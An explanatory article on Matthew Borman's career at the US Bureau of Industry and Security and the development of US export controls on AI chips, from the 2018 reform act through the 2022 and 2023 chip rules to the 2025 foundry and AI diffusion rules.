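# Matthew Borman and US export controls on AI chips

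## Borman's career and the export-control system he helped run

Matthew S. Borman is an American lawyer who worked on export controls at the US Commerce Department from 1992 until early 2025. For most of that time he was the senior career official in the branch that writes and administers the controls. Export controls require companies to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries, firms or people. The most disputed controls in recent years have restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence.

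The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has about 500 staff, runs the export-control system. According to Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026), it covers everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. Its chip rules are still changing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule issued in November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the bureau had issued in Borman's last weeks there.

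### From staff attorney to senior career official

Borman joined the Commerce Department as an attorney in the office of its chief counsel for export administration. According to his official biography, BIS's *Matthew S. Borman*, he worked there on attempts to revise the Export Administration Act (the 1979 statute that then governed export controls), on congressional investigations and on cooperation with foreign governments. That cooperation included helping former Soviet republics and Warsaw Pact states write export-control laws, according to CSIS's *Matthew S. Borman*. He later became acting chief of the office's enforcement and litigation division, which advised the bureau's enforcement arm, including on administrative penalty cases.

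In 2001 Borman became Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. The 1979 act expired that August, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking a separate emergency-powers law (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). This arrangement lasted until 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Borman helped draft. He remained Deputy Assistant Secretary until 2024, according to BIS, or 2023, according to *Matthew S. Borman*, a biography published by Akin, the law firm he later joined. He then became the first Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade and Technology Security, overseeing the bureau's deputy assistant secretaries in that field.

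Besides its work on chips, Borman's office ran investigations under Section 232, the law that lets a president restrict imports on national-security grounds. CSIS credits him with issuing decisions on about 500,000 requests to be excluded from the steel and aluminium tariffs.

When Akin (2025) announced that it had hired Borman, it credited him with driving "virtually every significant export control policy program" of the past 20 years. The same words appear in a profile by Service to America Medals, a programme that honours federal employees, which attributes them to Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Joe Biden. The claim is therefore praise from one former superior, later repeated by an employer. It is good evidence that Borman was involved in most of the bureau's major work, but much weaker evidence about who chose the policies.

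### What an export control does

Most of the items in dispute are dual-use, meaning that they have civil uses as well as uses related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern these items. The regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that no other agency controls, according to BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the EAR.

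Suppose a firm in California designs an AI processor, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a data-centre company in a third country wants to buy a thousand of them. The exporter must establish whether the chip is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items in the United States generally are, as are US-origin items anywhere in the world. A foreign-made product can come under the EAR in two ways. It may contain more than a set share of controlled American content, or it may be the "direct product" of technology, software, a plant or a major plant component, such as a chipmaking machine, that the rules specify. Under the second test, known as the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with no American parts can still need US permission to be shipped from Taiwan to its buyer.

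If the chip is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number, a technical description and one or more reasons for control. The exporter then checks those reasons against the buyer's country in a table called the Country Chart, which shows whether the sale needs a licence. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. It specifies the item, the parties and the end use, and BIS can revoke it without notice. Sometimes a licence exception removes the need to apply.

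An item that passes all these tests may still need a licence because of the buyer or the purpose, for instance if it is going to a weapons programme. The rules also define "export" unusually broadly. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in a Texas office has made a "deemed export".

Most trade needs no licensing review, because most items are not on the control list or need a licence for only a few destinations. BIS still handled nearly 38,000 applications in the 2023 fiscal year and approved 85 percent of them, in an average of 38 days, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by TTNews.

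The Entity List restricts trade with named foreign parties. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) trace it to February 1997, when the bureau began publishing the names of foreign parties that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. When a listed party is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, the exporter needs a licence for the items specified in that party's entry, often everything subject to the EAR. Licence applications usually face a presumption of denial.

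A listing does not cover items outside the EAR, and it does not automatically extend to a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending listings to affiliates owned 50 percent or more by listed parties, but it suspended the rule for a year after trade talks between President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

### How four departments settle a dispute

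Commerce issues the licence, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. BIS's *Part 750* sets the timetable. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must act on it or refer it to the other departments. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a recommendation to deny must cite a basis in statute and regulation. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up these levels:

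| Level | Who decides | Time to decide | Who may appeal, within five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce selects | 14 days after the departments' deadline | A department, through a Senate-confirmed official |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote; Commerce's Assistant Secretary for Export Administration chairs | 11 days | The head of a dissenting department |
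| Export Administration Review Board | The Secretaries of Commerce (chair), State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 11 days | The head of a dissenting department |
| President | The President | No limit | No one |

An application must be decided or referred to the President within 90 days, though the clock stops for steps such as a check on the foreign buyer. Commerce has less control as an application moves up. At the lowest level, a chair chosen by Commerce decides alone after hearing from the other agencies. On the Review Board, Commerce has one of four votes and can be outvoted.

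A separate body, the End-User Review Committee, makes Entity List decisions. It consists of the same four departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can hold up a removal that the others favour. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee and then to higher levels, as it can with a licence.

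Borman's office acted at the end of this process, after the committee had decided. The Deputy Assistant Secretary signs the reply to a company that has asked to come off the list. He also signs "is informed" letters, which BIS uses to tell one company directly about a licence requirement instead of amending the public rules. Borman signed such letters as the holder of that post, so his signature is little evidence of what he wanted.

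### Career staff and political appointees

Political appointees vote at the upper levels. An Under Secretary heads BIS, and below are two Assistant Secretaries, one for Export Administration and one for enforcement. Presidents nominate all three and the Senate confirms them, and they usually leave with the administration that chose them. Borman stayed on from 2001 under administrations of both parties. Estevez said in the Service to America Medals profile that once the leadership had settled on a strategy, Borman was the first person he consulted about how to carry it out.

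Drafting the rules takes a good deal of judgement. BIS defends the length of the EAR by arguing that exact technical parameters let exporters judge for themselves whether they need a licence, whereas vaguer language would leave them dependent on officials' rulings. Careful drafting also prevents loopholes. An appointee may decide that China should not have the most advanced chips, but someone has to turn that decision into a technical threshold, and a slight change in the threshold changes which products are legal to export. A drafter with two decades' experience has influence over that choice even without a vote.

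An undated Commerce Department page lists Borman as Acting Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, so at some point he filled the political post above his career one. The holder of that post chairs the Advisory Committee.

The custom of leaving routine cases to career staff weakened in 2025. Earlier under secretaries rarely looked at individual applications, several people told Bloomberg. Jeffrey Kessler, who took the post that year, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau's operations acknowledged the tighter control but denied that it had caused a backlog.

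### Removal and the move to Akin

The change had begun before Kessler arrived. In early February 2025 BIS put many new licence applications on hold while James Rockas, then acting under secretary, reviewed them. A former senior official complained in letters to senators that Rockas was breaking the 2018 law by personally deciding cases on which the departments had already agreed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025).

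Reuters reported Borman's removal on 21 February 2025, according to *Trump's recent hawkish moves on China policies and personnel*, a post in the Sinocism newsletter. A short early version by the Reuters reporters Alper and Freifeld said the administration had asked him to resign. The fuller version, *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say*, said it had forced him out. The two accounts are compatible, and both rely on the same three unnamed people. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Reuters described the move as part of Trump's wider effort to shrink the government and oust career officials. It did not give Borman's last day in the post.

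Eileen Albanese, who directed the office that processes licences for semiconductors and other items under national-security controls, left at the same time. Two of Reuters' three sources said the administration had forced her out too.

Former officials reacted with alarm. Eric Hirschhorn, who once headed BIS, told Reuters that Borman "is the heart of BIS". William Reinsch, another former senior export-control official, called him "really indispensable" in Export Compliance Daily, citing his lead role in writing the 2022 controls on Russia. They belonged to Borman's professional circle, and some soon became his colleagues again. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary who praised both officials to Reuters, works at Akin, which hired them within eleven weeks. Borman also joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where Reinsch was already an adviser.

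Meghan Harris, who held senior posts at BIS and the National Security Council in Trump's first term, said that the new team wanted an AI chip rule that was "stronger but simpler", and that losing expert drafters would slow the rule down.

Observers disagreed about what the removal meant for China policy. Sinocism grouped it with moves that could signal a harder line and bad news for chip companies. Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a think tank, thought controls might loosen as part of a deal with Beijing. In The Korea Times' *Trump's US government shake-up hits agency enforcing export controls aimed at China* (2025), he called the department "a victim, not a target" of general disorder.

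A year later, Harris's forecast looked sound. Timura and Toussaint, lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn, found that BIS was issuing fewer new rules and preferred shorter, less technical ones. It is unclear whether the loss of drafters caused this, since the new leadership may have wanted simpler rules. The lawyers also saw an opportunity for exporters, because officials with no attachment to the old system might listen to proposals for changing it.

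On 6 May 2025 Akin announced that Borman had joined as senior counsel and Albanese as senior regulatory adviser. Akin says Borman helps "global clients" navigate US export controls, so the firm earns fees from companies subject to the rules he discusses in public. His position as a non-resident senior technical expert at CSIS does not remove that interest. It is not obvious how the interest would affect his views, since a client may want looser controls, but complicated controls bring a trade practice more work. Borman's reputation is also tied to many of the rules, because he spent two decades helping to write and run them.

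## From the 2018 law on emerging technologies to the October 2022 chip rule

Unlike earlier export-control statutes, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) has no expiry date, as Fergusson and colleagues point out. CSIS says Borman played a central role in drafting the act but doesn't say which provisions he worked on. Much of his public work over the next few years concerned Section 1758, which required the government to identify important technologies that it did not yet control and decide how to control them.

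When Congress wrote Section 1758, it was also rewriting the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies. The first version of the CFIUS bill would have extended the committee's reach to some outbound deals. Akin Gump (2018), the law firm Borman later joined, traced Section 1758 to concerns about that proposal. According to the firm, the section essentially put into law a 2012 procedure that let the United States control a new item alone while it tried to persuade allies to adopt the same control within three years.

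### What Section 1758 requires

The U.S. Code (2018) sets out a process that starts with a standing review, led by the president, in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already under the stricter existing controls. The agencies draw on public information, classified intelligence, CFIUS cases and the advice of industry committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The process must also include public notice and a comment period.

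Commerce then decides how strict the control will be, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. It can tell a particular company that it needs a licence before the regulation is finished. It does not have to require a licence when a company sells a finished item that it generally offers to its customers.

In the last step, the Secretary of State must propose adding each technology to the control lists of the relevant multilateral regimes, which are groups of supplier countries that agree on common controls. For most dual-use goods, the regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement. If a regime has not adopted the control after three years, the US agency in charge may decide whether the United States should keep it alone.

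These steps protect exporters from careless or pointless controls, but they take time, and a technology can spread while officials are still consulting.

### Two notices and a run of missed dates

In November 2018, BIS published a notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, listing 14 broad categories in which it might look for technologies to control. The entry for artificial intelligence had 11 examples, including computer vision, natural language processing and "AI chipsets". Other entries covered microprocessors, advanced computing, quantum technology and hypersonics. BIS asked how it should define an emerging technology, how mature one should be before it warranted control, and how controls would affect American leadership. Borman's signature on the notice shows that he issued it, but not who chose the categories.

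BIS had received about 200 comments by the close of the comment period in January 2019, according to JD Supra's *Update on U.S. Government Review of "Emerging and Foundational" Technologies*. Trade groups and companies worried that the government would restrict whole fields of research, and do so unilaterally. Borman tried to reassure them in October 2019 when he spoke to a BIS advisory committee on sensors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Releasing Proposed Emerging Tech Controls in 'Next Few Weeks'* (2019). He said he had heard that some companies were thinking of moving research abroad because they did not know what controls were coming. He said the controls would be "very specific", written at the level of single entries on the control list, and would not cover AI, robotics or quantum computing as general categories.

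Borman wanted companies to tell BIS whether the wording of each proposal was clear, and whether the technology was available only in the United States and allied countries. The second point was "a key issue", because a control has little effect if buyers can get the same technology elsewhere. He also hoped to consult allies before the controls took effect, but so far BIS had talked mostly with Japan.

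The proposals were repeatedly delayed. In July 2019 Borman said that a separate notice on foundational technologies would come out in "weeks". In October he expected it before the end of the year, and in December, at a forum in Brussels, he expected it in early January. BIS published it on 27 August 2020. At the Brussels forum he also said that the first proposed controls on emerging technologies, which in October had been due "within the next few weeks", would probably have to wait until the new year. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Propose First Set of Emerging Tech Controls in Six Areas* (2019) attributed the delays partly to a lengthy interagency review. BIS had set up interagency working groups to speed up the work. "We optimistically called them 'sprint groups,'" Borman said. The bureau was also late with its proposals for the 2020 Wassenaar round.

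BIS's acting under secretary stepped down in August 2019. Borman told the advisory committee that the bureau was reporting to the Commerce Department's deputy secretary, whom officials were still trying "to get up to speed".

Officials used "emerging" for technologies that no one had yet developed commercially and "foundational" for those already in wide use but not controlled. The foundational group is far larger, and controlling it cuts into existing sales. Borman said it was hard even to describe such technologies well enough for the public to comment usefully.

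Borman also signed the second notice, BIS's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020). In it, BIS was still asking how to define "foundational technologies", though it made clear that the term would include physical goods and software as well as know-how. BIS named semiconductor manufacturing equipment as a possible foundational technology because such equipment could be tied to military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela. The notice imposed no controls. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Request for Public Comment on Foundational Technologies* (2020) described the rulemaking as "still at a conceptual stage" two years after ECRA.

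BIS had a much faster tool, the "is informed" letter, which can stop a sale even if the item is on no control list. Borman recommended it to the Europeans in Brussels. "I can literally send them a letter," he said. He added that BIS used the power sparingly but more often than before, and had recently used it to deal with a "very advanced" AI export to a country of concern.

### The charge that BIS moved too slowly

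In June 2021 the staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised Commerce for being slow to identify the technologies that Section 1758 covers. The delay also affected investment reviews, because technologies controlled under Section 1758 count as "critical technologies" when CFIUS examines a deal. The department replied that it had already issued rules on emerging technologies and would issue more.

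Borman's forecasts support the critics on timing. But a count of Section 1758 rules understates what BIS was doing about Chinese computing. In April 2021, for instance, it put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, including the chip designer Phytium. It is also hard to say how much of the delay was the bureau's fault, since the law required it to work through other departments and Borman did not say publicly which of them caused delays.

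In May 2022 BIS stopped trying to separate emerging from foundational technologies and said it would call them all "Section 1758 technologies". BIS (2022) attributed the change to the difficulty of distinguishing the two, which Borman had described to the advisory committee more than two years earlier.

That August BIS controlled four more technologies in BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022):

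- gallium oxide, a semiconductor material for devices that must withstand high voltages or temperatures
- diamond, for the same use
- design software for chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current
- pressure gain combustion, which could make gas turbines more than 10 percent more efficient

The design software mattered most for computing because it was used to design gate-all-around transistors, which BIS considered essential for making chips at 3 nanometres and below. BIS was implementing four controls that Wassenaar governments had already agreed to in December 2021. Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, signed the rule. None of the four controls covered the AI processors that Chinese companies were buying at the time.

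### What the October 2022 rule controlled

BIS imposed controls on those processors two months later, using its general powers under ECRA rather than Section 1758. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that the "urgent need" to counter China's actions ruled out the notice and comment period that Section 1758 requires. BIS released the rule on 7 October and took comments until December, while the controls were already in force.

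The policy behind the rule had also changed. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, given at a public briefing, Kendler (2022) cited a recent argument by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Sullivan argued that the United States had tried to stay a certain distance ahead of its competitors but should now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Kendler said that AI could speed up military decisions and planning and support surveillance that violated human rights. Because China was working to remove the barriers between its civilian and military sectors, BIS thought it could no longer rely on exporters to tell a harmless buyer from a military one.

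Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its computing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation was at least 4,800. A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If it ran at several bit lengths, the highest product counted. Connection speed mattered because training a large AI model means spreading the work over many chips, which must constantly exchange results.

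**Supercomputers.** The rule also required a licence for chips and many other items if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A chip not powerful enough to be restricted under the test above could still need a licence if it was going into one of these supercomputers.

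**Chip factories.** For a Chinese plant making sufficiently advanced chips, an exporter needed a licence for anything subject to the EAR, down to ordinary parts. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

| Type of chip | Factories covered |
|---|---|
| Logic, which does the computing | 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors |
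| DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND, used for storage | 128 layers or more |

BIS would presume denial of license applications for Chinese-owned plants and judge applications for plants owned by companies from the United States or allied countries case by case. It also directly restricted certain chipmaking machines and items that would help China build its own machines.

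**US persons** (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) now needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even if the equipment contained nothing American. BIS used an existing power to restrict US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons and that an engineer servicing a machine could not know where the chips would end up. It then notified all US persons at once through the "is informed" procedure, which usually concerns a single company. Kendler's *Written Presentation* to an advisory committee (2022) later clarified that clerical work, such as arranging shipment or preparing financial records, generally did not need a licence.

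Most of the relevant chips are made outside the United States, so controls on American exports alone would have missed them. BIS therefore created two foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and computers bound for China and one for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. It extended a third to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS also required a licence for Chinese companies to send abroad advanced chip designs they had developed with certain US software. Otherwise a company could have had a foreign factory make the chip and then imported it.

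BIS expected the rule to produce about 1,700 more licence applications a year, a small addition to its usual caseload. That number is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because companies have little reason to apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

### The evidence for Borman's part

Kendler signed the October 2022 rule and presented it to the public. The press release quoted her, Under Secretary Alan Estevez and Matthew Axelrod, who headed enforcement. The rule directed companies with questions about the licence requirements to Eileen Albanese, the licensing official who later left BIS at the same time as Borman. Borman's name appears in neither the rule nor the press release. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez described the controls as a continuation of work by the first Trump administration, particularly by Matt Pottinger, then deputy national security adviser, and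 did not mention Borman. CSIS's list of policies in which Borman played a central role includes ECRA, the trade restrictions on Russia and work with "key technology suppliers", but does not name the October 2022 rule.

The October 2022 rule gave Borman, as Deputy Assistant Secretary, the sole power to issue or direct "is informed" notices about goods that might reach a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory. Similar letters had preceded the rule. BIS acknowledged in its press release that it had recently placed "company-specific restrictions" on advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD had announced that they were affected, and a question submitted for Kendler's briefing named the chips as Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. Kendler would not say whether BIS had sent the letters. If they followed the usual procedure, then judging by Borman's powers, he issued them or directed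 someone else to.

The rule's form also fits Borman's 2019 argument for controls that were "technically based" and aimed at specific items. Kendler told the companies at her briefing that the new controls depended on a chip's technical parameters and not on any definition of AI. But BIS also departed from the approach Borman had described. It gave companies no chance to comment beforehand, and although it had consulted allies, it acted before they adopted matching controls. Estevez and Kendler may have overruled Borman on these points, or he may have decided that the situation had changed. These documents do not show which, or who chose the figures of 4,800 and 600.

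### How the A800 passed in 2022 and failed in 2023

Exact thresholds help exporters, but a chip designer can also use them to work out how much performance to remove. Nvidia rated its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, so the chip met both of the 2022 tests and needed a licence for China.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. BIS required a licence only for chips that met both tests, so this one change removed the requirement, and Nvidia could sell the A800 in China for about a year. The slower connection did handicap training across many chips.

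BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with two rules that it said would reinforce the 2022 controls, one on chipmaking equipment and the other on advanced chips. In the chip rule it dropped the connection test and used two other measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is essentially the old product of speed and bit length. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. A chip now fell into the most restricted group if it had either:

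- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The A800 has a die of about 826 square millimetres, which gives these results:

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

Performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

| Measure | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed × bit length (TPP from 2023) | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Connection speed, GB/s (2022 only) | 600 | 600 | 400 |
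| Performance density (2023 only) | 5.92 | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? | | Yes | No |
| Licence needed for China under the 2023 rule? | | Yes | Yes |

The A800's TPP alone was high enough to subject it to the controls. BIS needed performance density to block a different workaround, in which a company sells smaller chips and the customer connects more of them. If Nvidia had cut the A800's design exactly in half, the TPP would have fallen to 2,496, well below 4,800, but the die would have shrunk to 413 square millimetres and the density would have stayed at 6.04, so the chip would still have needed a licence. To escape the most restricted group, a designer would have to cut the TPP below 1,600, or keep it below 4,800 and spread the computing over more silicon, which makes each unit of performance more expensive. BIS also created a second group for somewhat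 weaker chips, and companies could export some of them after notifying the bureau.

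## The January 2025 rules on chip factories and AI diffusion

The 2023 thresholds worked only if someone knew a chip's true performance. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, often depend on their customers for that information. In December 2024, BIS issued a rule on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory in AI processors) and chipmaking equipment. In the Biden administration's final week, it addressed the foundry problem with a rule on what foundries must check, and issued another rule on where in the world companies could send AI chips.

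### Why foundries could not rely on their customers

Borman signed the foundry due diligence rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 16 January. BIS had seen persistent attempts to evade its chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A designer could order a controlled chip from a foundry, understate its performance and send it on to China. The foundry could do little to detect this, because its contract might forbid it to study the customer's confidential design file, and even with the file it might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

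In 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence. But chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it. Packaging can join several pieces of silicon, called dies, into one more powerful product, which the foundry would never see.

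BIS therefore wanted foundries to rely on facts they could verify. A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can determine the number of transistors with the packager's help.

### The presumption and the ways to overcome it

Under the rule, BIS presumes that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if the foundry makes it at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption applies when a foundry or packager exports the chip, usually to the designer or to another packager. It covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI, so BIS provided three ways to overcome it:

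| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorised" |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit |
| An outside packager | It is on BIS's approved list and confirms that the count is below the limit |

BIS initially approved 33 designers, most of them American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. The End-User Review Committee, which also decides Entity List cases, vets new applicants. It considers their compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion.

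An authorised designer has not been through this vetting, but it must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up largely of US allies and members of multilateral control regimes. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The designer must also give information to the foundry, which reports to BIS every quarter on the chips it has sold to the designer. The foundry also fills in a vetting form, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

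BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would keep it only by applying for approval, and then for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) later moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole packaged product. For products without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including TSMC and Samsung, to confirm the count.

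### One order from an unlisted designer

Suppose that in 2025 a start-up in Singapore asks a Taiwanese foundry to make what it calls a video processor, using a 5-nanometre process. The presumption applies because that process is more advanced than 16/14 nanometres.

The foundry first looks at the designer. The start-up is not on the approved list, and it cannot be authorised because Singapore is in neither of the eligible country groups. Its own description of the chip therefore cannot overcome the presumption.

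The next step is to count the transistors. The rule uses an approximation: the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, multiplied by the area of the die. If the process can fit 100 million and the die measures 180 square millimetres, the result is:

100 million × 180 = 18 billion transistors

The start-up cannot lower this figure by saying it left part of the die empty, because the formula uses the transistor density the process can achieve. If the foundry packages the die itself in Taiwan, it can confirm a transistor count below 30 billion and overcome the presumption.

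If the start-up put two of these dies in one package, the total would be 36 billion transistors, which is over the limit in 2025. The package would still be over the limit in 2027, and it would be under the limit in 2029 only if it had no high-bandwidth memory.

If the start-up sends even the single 18-billion-transistor die to a packager that BIS has not approved, nobody can give a confirmation that BIS would accept. The foundry must then treat the die as a controlled AI chip and, under the rule as written, apply for a licence. It cannot use either of the two main licence exceptions for such chips, because BIS reserved them for chips from approved or authorised designers.

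Transistor count is a rough substitute for performance. A large chip can exceed 30 billion transistors without being useful for AI, and a buyer might combine several smaller chips outside the package. BIS accepted this imprecision because it thought a product below the limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. The rule mainly burdens small designers outside the favoured countries. BIS expected only 375 more licence applications a year, because designers in the favoured countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

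The rule also let BIS use "is informed" letters to tell a company that particular foreign-made goods fell under the foreign direct product rules. Only the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary, a post Borman then held, or the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade could issue or direct such a letter.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule divided the world

By 2023 BIS required licences to send advanced chips to China and several other groups of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. BIS was worried that Chinese companies were getting chips through third countries or using them in data centres abroad. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025), the rule was also meant to reward countries and companies that accepted security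 measures with access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips.

The rule treated buyers differently depending on where they and their parent companies were based. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips in any of those places under a licence exception, without a quota. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries.

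Well over 100 countries fell between these groups, among them India, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. BIS would generally approve licences for each of them up to a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so the quota works out as follows:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 chips

Small orders did not count against the quota. A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a separate exception.

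Companies that wanted to build large data centres could apply for advance authorisation, which spared them a licence for each shipment. BIS offered two kinds:

- **Universal authorisation** was for companies based in the United States or the 18 partners. They could build in most countries but could keep no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside this group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
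- **National authorisation** was for companies based in the middle group of countries. Each one needed separate approval for every country where it built, and could install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027.

These limits let American cloud companies expand abroad while keeping most of the computing power in the United States and allied countries. Operators in both programmes also had to meet security standards.

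The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying for the training. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not control weights that developers had published.

The foundry rule relied partly on the diffusion rule, which created both the worldwide licence requirement that foundries faced if they could not overcome the presumption and the two licence exceptions limited to approved and authorised designers. Cancelling one rule would therefore leave gaps in the other.

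### The objections and the May 2025 announcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government was rushing through a major change without proper consultation, days before a new president took office. Foreign partners also protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the later rule.

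On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on trade risks, this was 48 hours before the requirements were due to begin, and BIS had called them "burdensome". BIS also argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told his staff not to enforce the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* (2025).

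These arguments were strongest against the quotas, which restricted countries with no particular record of diversion. They did not address BIS's original concern, shared by the new leadership, about chips reaching Chinese companies through third countries. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued on the same day, one each on chips used to train AI models, preventing diversion, and the legal risks of dealing in advanced Chinese chips.

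The announcement did not repeal the diffusion rule, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a BIS advisory committee in June 2025 that she would advise companies to follow the published text. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). The decision not to enforce the rule also made it unclear which older controls still applied. BIS later had to clarify that companies still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms in other countries, a requirement that dated from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*.

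### Borman and the diffusion rule

Borman was still at BIS when it issued the diffusion rule, but there is little evidence of his role in it. The Federal Register's entry for BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the bureau but no signatory.

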